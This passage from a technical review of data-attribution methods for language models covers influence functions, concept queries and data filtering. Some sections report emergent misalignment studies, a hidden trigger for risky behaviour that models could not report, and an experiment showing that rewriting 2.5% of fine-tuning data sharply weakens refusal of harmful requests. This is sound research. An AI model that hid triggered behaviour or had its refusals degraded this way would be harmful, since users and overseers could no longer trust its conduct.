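For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Sentences with one entity are far more common, which gives them a numerical advantage like that of the indirect sentences in grammar. They might also teach the model that Paris is a likely answer to questions about capitals. But 22% of the top sentences had no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which is hard to defend as evidence for any fact beyond the city's existence. The researchers attribute the high ranking of such sentences to the normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

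### Explicit facts and text search

Influence methods can also miss explicit statements in a smaller pool. In a *DATE-LM* test on real facts, each query had ten supporting examples in a training set of 6,708. On Llama 3.2 1B, Recall@50 was 0.86 for BM25, 0.45 for RepSim, 0.17 for the best gradient-based method, and 0.09 for EK-FAC.

This comparison uses an entailment key, and nobody retrained the model without the ten examples to check whether it had learned the facts from them. So a low score could mean that EK-FAC found other sources, or that it failed. Failure is quite likely, because EK-FAC did much better on CATT after Yu and colleagues corrected its token scores. Neither *DATE-LM* nor Sindlinger and colleagues applied those corrections, so their low figures for facts may understate what the methods can do.

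### Earlier results from pretraining

Two older studies, from 2024 and 2025, examined much larger models. In the first, Chang and colleagues traced the facts known by an 8-billion-parameter model. For "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of", with the answer "Paris", the top-ranked source they show is a short biography that explicitly states his place of birth.

TrackStar often gave high ranks to passages that did not state the fact, and BM25 was better at finding those that did. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on the highest-ranked passages, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than BM25's did. They found that many of the influential passages that don't state the fact support the answer by strengthening general expectations, such as which names or places usually follow a phrase. For instance, a passage about other French painters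 born in Paris makes Paris a better guess for David's birthplace.

That passage is arguably weak indirect evidence. In natural text, evidence for a particular fact is hard to distinguish from a general expectation that happens to favour the right answer. A random label like City 50337 makes the distinction clearer. Because the measure uses an extra training step, it shows what a passage can add to a finished model, which may not be what the model originally learned from it.

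In the other study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, supporting documents ranked in the top 500 for only 30% to 55% of factual queries. For reasoning questions, such as simple arithmetic, documents containing the answer almost never ranked in the top 500. A document tended to have similar influence on different questions of the same type, which Ruis and colleagues took as a sign that it taught a procedure.

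The reasoning result shows that documents that don't contain the answer can dominate an influence ranking. But learning to reason is still quite different from inferring a latent fact. Documents that teach a model to add give it a method to apply to the numbers in the prompt. They don't jointly imply that 7 + 5 is 12 in the way that the distances imply that City 50337 is Paris. The ranking also remains an estimate, because retraining models of this size without the top documents would have been far too expensive.

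Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, consider the scores of single documents too noisy to show which parts of a pretraining corpus support an ability. They studied social and scientific reasoning in OLMo3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, by dividing its pretraining corpus into regions and adding up the TrackStar scores within each one. They then checked selected regions by unlearning, which means training the model to lose what it had learned from those regions, and compared the results with those from unlearning random documents on the same topics.

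Adding up scores could also help with City 50337, because thousands of weak scores might each be indistinguishable from noise but clearly positive as a group. Adding reduces only random error, so the sum can still badly underestimate the group's effect, as the ridge example showed. It also requires knowing which documents to group together.

### Whether grammar can stand in for facts

In these studies, explicit sources rank highest when they closely resemble the query and are common enough to fill the top of the list, as with "There are few cars". They also tend to rank highest when the experimenter has kept only the queries that depend on them. Indirect sources are more common than explicit ones further down the list and for rare constructions with few direct examples. For facts, the top of the list often contains documents that mention part of the fact, but no one has established by retraining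 how many of those documents are sources.

Grammar resembles a latent fact in that many training documents each contribute a little and no single one is necessary. But direct evidence in grammar, such as "The boy hurt himself," illustrates a rule without stating it, so it differs from indirect evidence mostly in how similar its structure is to the test sentence. For a latent fact, indirect evidence such as a city's distance from Santiago differs in kind from an explicit statement such as "City 50337 is Paris."

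The similarity between a training example and the test matters for methods that use gradients. To predict the last word of "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", a model has to choose a pronoun that agrees with the subject, and the test requires much the same prediction. Training on the sentence and improving on the test probably change some of the same parameters in the same way. Predicting a distance to City 50337 has much less in common with naming the city.

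Each sentence with a correct reflexive supports the grammatical rule a little by itself, so adding the sentences' scores gives a reasonable approximation of the effect of removing them, as long as the removal is small. Adding scores is much less suitable for the distances to City 50337, because they identify the city in combination.

Oba and colleagues also planted indirect examples of grammar, but their model learned little from most of them. The success of Dai and colleagues depended on a large natural corpus, where thousands of related sentences support a rule. Nobody could plant that much varied evidence about one invented city without changing most of the corpus.

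Of the tasks in *Connecting the Dots*, Coins is the most like grammar. Each flip shifts the model's estimate on its own, many flips shift it in the same direction, and no single flip is necessary. The grammar results therefore give some reason to expect that influence functions could find the flips that favour an answer. They give much less reason to expect this for Locations or Parity Learning, where a document may be useful only in combination with other documents.

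## Tracing the learned concept instead of one answer

Gradient-based methods usually start from one prompt and one answer, such as a question about City 50337 answered with "Paris". The gradient of that answer reflects everything that would make "Paris" more likely, including knowledge of where the city is, a preference for famous cities, and a habit of answering in one word. A document that teaches the preference or the habit can outrank one that gives the city's distance from Santiago, which is real evidence but looks nothing like the query.

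### How much of the gradient is format

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied the task and the answer format separately. They rewrote five sets of questions, on subjects such as trivia, school maths and code, in seven formats, including true/false and several styles of multiple choice, and compared the gradients of the answers. Gradients for different tasks in the same format had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while those for the same task in different kinds of format, such as true/false and multiple choice, had a cosine similarity of about 0. The pattern held across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

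These are averages over 64 examples from each set, so nearly every comparison is between different questions. Two documents about the same fact might match even if their sets do not match on average. But the result still suggests that latent facts may be hard to trace, because their test questions differ in form from the training documents.

### Contrasting two answers

One remedy is to subtract the influence on a wrong answer. If q_Paris and q_Tokyo are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the two answers to the same prompt, the contrastive influence of a document is

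I(d, Paris) − I(d, Tokyo) = −(q_Paris − q_Tokyo)ᵀH⁻¹g.

Both answers are one-word names of famous cities, so taking the difference between them cancels much of what they share. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) proposes this contrast for tracing mistakes in generated text. The contrast adds little when only two answers are possible, because raising the probability of one already lowers that of the other. The grammar studies applied the same idea to pairs of sentences.

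For a latent fact, the choice of wrong answer changes which documents count as evidence. Santiago is about 17,200 kilometres from Tokyo, so a distance of 11,800 clearly favours Paris over Tokyo. But London is almost exactly as far from Santiago as Paris is, and a contrast with London should give the same document a score close to zero. An experimenter could average over many wrong cities. Using the log-odds of "Paris" as the query's score does something similar, since

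∇log[p/(1 − p)] = ∇log p − Σ_w [p_w/(1 − p)] · ∇log p_w,

where p is the probability of "Paris" and the sum runs over every other possible next token w. This is a contrast with all the alternatives, weighted by how likely the model finds them, though some will be words like "The" instead of cities.

Another option is to keep the answer and change the label, by subtracting the influence on "Paris" when the prompt asks about an unused code. This removes the general preference for Paris but not the name shortcut. Because the two prompts differ in the label, distractors that mention City 50337 could still score highly.

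### A direction inside the model as the query

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a concept. Each layer of a model turns the text into a list of numbers called activations, and researchers have found directions in these activations that correspond to concepts or traits. If v is such a direction and a(x) the activations on a prompt x, then vᵀa(x) measures how strongly the concept is present. Kowal and colleagues use this as the score to trace:

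I_v(d) = −q_vᵀH⁻¹g, where q_v = ∇(vᵀa(x)).

The rest of the influence function is unchanged, and EK-FAC estimates the curvature. The direction can come from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into directions people can often interpret.

They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets (extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty maths), each mixed half and half with harmless examples. They then ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" trait, retrained without either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples, and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 100.

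Concept Influence separated the good and bad examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Kowal and colleagues also found that training on a small part of the data could do more harm than training on all of it. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while a subset chosen by influence gave about 10. On a second trait, sycophancy, one of the methods described below that need less compute did best on two of the datasets.

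In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The researchers grouped the training data by topic and compared the two kinds of query. Ordinary influence functions pointed to legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The Concept Influence topics are closer to the trait, but they may still not be its cause.

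### Faster approximations

Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues derive two faster scores from it:

1. They replace the curvature H with the identity matrix, which leaves a plain product of gradients.
2. Both gradients pass through the activations at the chosen layer, so the score becomes −vᵀM∇ₐL. Here ∇ₐL is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to the activations. M describes how far a parameter update made on the document carries over to the activations on the query.
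3. They replace M with the identity too. The query's prompt then drops out, leaving −vᵀ∇ₐL.
4. They approximate −∇ₐL by the difference between the activations on the document's answer, y, and on the answer the model would have written itself, y′. This gives a score called Projection Difference.
5. Leaving out y′ gives the simplest score, Vector Filter.

| Method | Score | Time for 1,000 examples |
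|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −qᵀH⁻¹g | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | −q_vᵀH⁻¹g | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | vᵀa(x, y) | 57 seconds |

Only Vector Filter is more than 20 times faster. The times for the top two methods also leave out the time needed to estimate the curvature, so the real gap is larger.

The fast scores worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour being tested, as with medical advice and extreme opinions. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths examples, which have little to do with evil on the surface. It did best on a real chat dataset, OpenAssistant. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3, while fine-tuning on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8 and the same ability to follow instructions.

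City 50337 is more like the maths case. Vector Filter checks whether a concept is active while the model reads a document. Before fine-tuning, the label means nothing to the model, so a distance to City 50337 shouldn't activate a direction for Paris. After fine-tuning, the label itself may activate that direction, in which case every document containing the label would score well, including the distractors. Neither ranking would separate the evidence from the other documents.

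*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against relying on activation alone. The researchers found directions that, when added to the activations, made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated such directions. The top documents were about villains and domination, which fits the concept, but fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model generated from the same content did.

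### Fine-tuning as one added vector

Research on inductive out-of-context reasoning suggests that fine-tuning can supply the direction a concept query needs. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* examines Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on the risky-choice, Locations and Functions tasks. The researchers fine-tuned a single layer with LoRA and recorded what the added parameters contributed at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 contributions nearly all lay along one line, so fine-tuning had done little more than add one vector to the activations, in varying amounts.

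They then trained such a vector directly, with the rest of the model frozen. For Locations and Functions, they added it only where the label appeared in the text. On all three tasks, the vector did at least as well as LoRA on the test questions. They suggest that the model already has a representation of, say, Tokyo, which other parts of the network use to answer questions about food or language, and that the vector makes the label activate that representation.

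### Using the vector to trace a latent fact

No one seems to have used such a vector as an attribution query for a latent fact, so what follows is inference. Suppose the only thing we train is a vector u, added to one layer wherever "City 50337" appears. The influence of a document on a direction v that stands for Paris is then

I_v(d) = −vᵀH⁻¹∇ᵤL(d).

This setting makes two approximations unnecessary. The vector has only a few thousand entries, so an experimenter could calculate H in full, including the links between parameters that EK-FAC drops. Because u is added directly to the activations, changing u shifts them by the same amount regardless of the text around the label. Replacing M with the identity is therefore exact for each occurrence of the label, if we measure the activations where u is added. The experimenter could also take the Newton step for a whole group of documents.

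The most serious way this could fail is that v may not be a direction the model uses. The obvious candidate for v is the difference between the activations on "Paris" and on the label, but the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with such differences. Vectors from different random seeds were not very similar to each other either. If several directions can make the model answer "Paris", a score along one of them may miss what the documents taught the model.

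Using the learned vector as v would avoid this mismatch but make the query circular, because any document that shaped the vector would get credit, including one that only taught the model to predict a number after the label. The experimenter could check what the vector contains by adding it to an unused label and asking the model which city that label stands for. Training another vector on shuffled distances would show how much of the ranking comes from the label and format.

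The account may also not describe ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers applied LoRA to all of Gemma's layers, the model learned almost nothing it could use on the Locations and Functions tests, so the successes with GPT-3.5 may depend on some other mechanism. Mixture of Functions has no label to attach a vector to. In another task, with a hidden trigger for risky behaviour, vectors fitted new examples of the training format almost perfectly, but the models could not report that they had a trigger.

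### When removing the top-ranked documents changes nothing

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested whether better queries and rankings are enough to control what a model learns. They used LoRA to fine-tune a version of OLMo 3 7B that had not yet been fine-tuned as a chat assistant, training it on about 25,000 examples. They picked seven behaviours that became more common after fine-tuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

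For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the examples with EK-FAC, a linear probe, a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and a language model that read every example. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Except for refusal, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% for that behaviour didn't reduce how often the model produced such phrases. The probe is essentially Vector Filter, so querying for a concept did not solve the problem.

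As a positive control, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed half of the data:

| Method for choosing what to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 67.6% | 6.1% |
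| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

Rosser and Lee conclude that their methods work on this simpler problem, which is fair for the probe and the judge. It isn't true of EK-FAC. Each model gave 800 answers, so its lead of 1.8 points over random removal could easily be chance. EK-FAC also found more of the bad examples than the activation comparison did, but left twice as much misalignment. Recall against a construction key can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removal, even when the key is accurate. (Kowal and colleagues had more success with influence functions on similar data. They took their queries from the fine-tuned model's own most evil answers, which may have helped.)

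Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. Almost every example might teach the behaviours a little, or the model might already have learned an assistant character that includes them, which any chat-like fine-tuning brings out. They lean towards the second explanation. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced the behaviours, although some were weaker and refusal did not increase. Adding back the highest-ranked refusal examples restored refusal. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model that had seen less assistant-like text.

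Commenters on the post mostly found this plausible, and one suggested that the cues that bring out such a character are spread across the text in ways people can't recognise. Another questioned the result on bold formatting. Rosser and Lee had removed bold from the training data without reducing it in the model's answers, but in this commenter's quick replication, removing it from the right examples did reduce it. The commenter warned that the replication might be flawed.

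For City 50337, removing this many documents could fail simply because the evidence is redundant. Even if all 2,522 documents in the top 10% of the Locations data were about the city, half of the evidence about it would remain. The experimenter can then remove the rest, but no one knows of a complete set of sources for the tendency to present both sides. Removing highly ranked sentences did work in the small grammar models, which had also learned everything from the corpus under study.

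### Changing documents instead of removing them

The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a similar view in an informal research update from 2026. Attribution usually estimates the effect of removing a small amount of data, and the team argues that this is the wrong tool when any large enough subset produces the behaviour. They fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, with answers either from a stronger Gemini model or from the OLMo dataset. The Gemini answers made the model doubt that the year was really 2026. Replacing them with OLMo answers on the 734 prompts that involved a date removed this doubt, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect, seemingly because related behaviour in the remaining answers was enough to produce it.

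Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied this difference with influence functions. They argue that a disappointing removal result can mean that the method found the wrong examples or that removing examples is an ineffective way to change the model. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their influence on abstention (declining to answer unanswerable questions). They then took the highest-scoring 2.5% and the lowest-scoring 2.5% and deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses to encourage or discourage abstention.

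Deleting or doubling the examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them moved abstention in the intended direction, generally by much more than rewriting random examples did. The experiment was repeated on refusal of harmful requests with OLMo2-7B. The table shows scores on three safety benchmarks, where higher is safer. "Selected" examples are those predicted by influence scores to strengthen refusal.

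| Change to 2.5% of the examples | WJB-Harmful | WildGuard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Delete selected | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Delete random | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Rewrite selected to discourage refusal | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Rewrite random to discourage refusal | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Much of the effect comes from the new responses. Rewriting random examples produced about half the drop on HarmBench and nearly all of it on WJB-Harmful. Choosing which examples to rewrite still made a clear difference on two of the three benchmarks.

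For abstention, rewriting examples from either end of the ranking often worked. Examples at both ends were also more related to unanswerable questions than the average example. The scores therefore seem better at identifying which examples are relevant to the behaviour than at predicting whether each one strengthens or weakens it. Luo and colleagues note that rewriting doesn't test the influence function's own prediction, which is about the effect of giving the original example more or less weight.

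An experimenter could adapt the test to City 50337 by changing the distances in the 250 highest-ranked documents to match Tokyo's location. Deleting 250 of 5,045 documents should have almost no effect, but making 250 of them contradict the rest might measurably lower the probability of "Paris". The experimenter would have to compare this with making the same change to 250 random documents about the city, since any false distance to City 50337 is evidence against Paris.

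Even then, a large effect would not show that the original documents had taught the model the fact. A distractor that mentions City 50337 without locating it would have just as large an effect if it were rewritten to give a distance from Tokyo. Rewriting shows where new evidence would have an effect, and for a planted label, that may be in any document containing the label.
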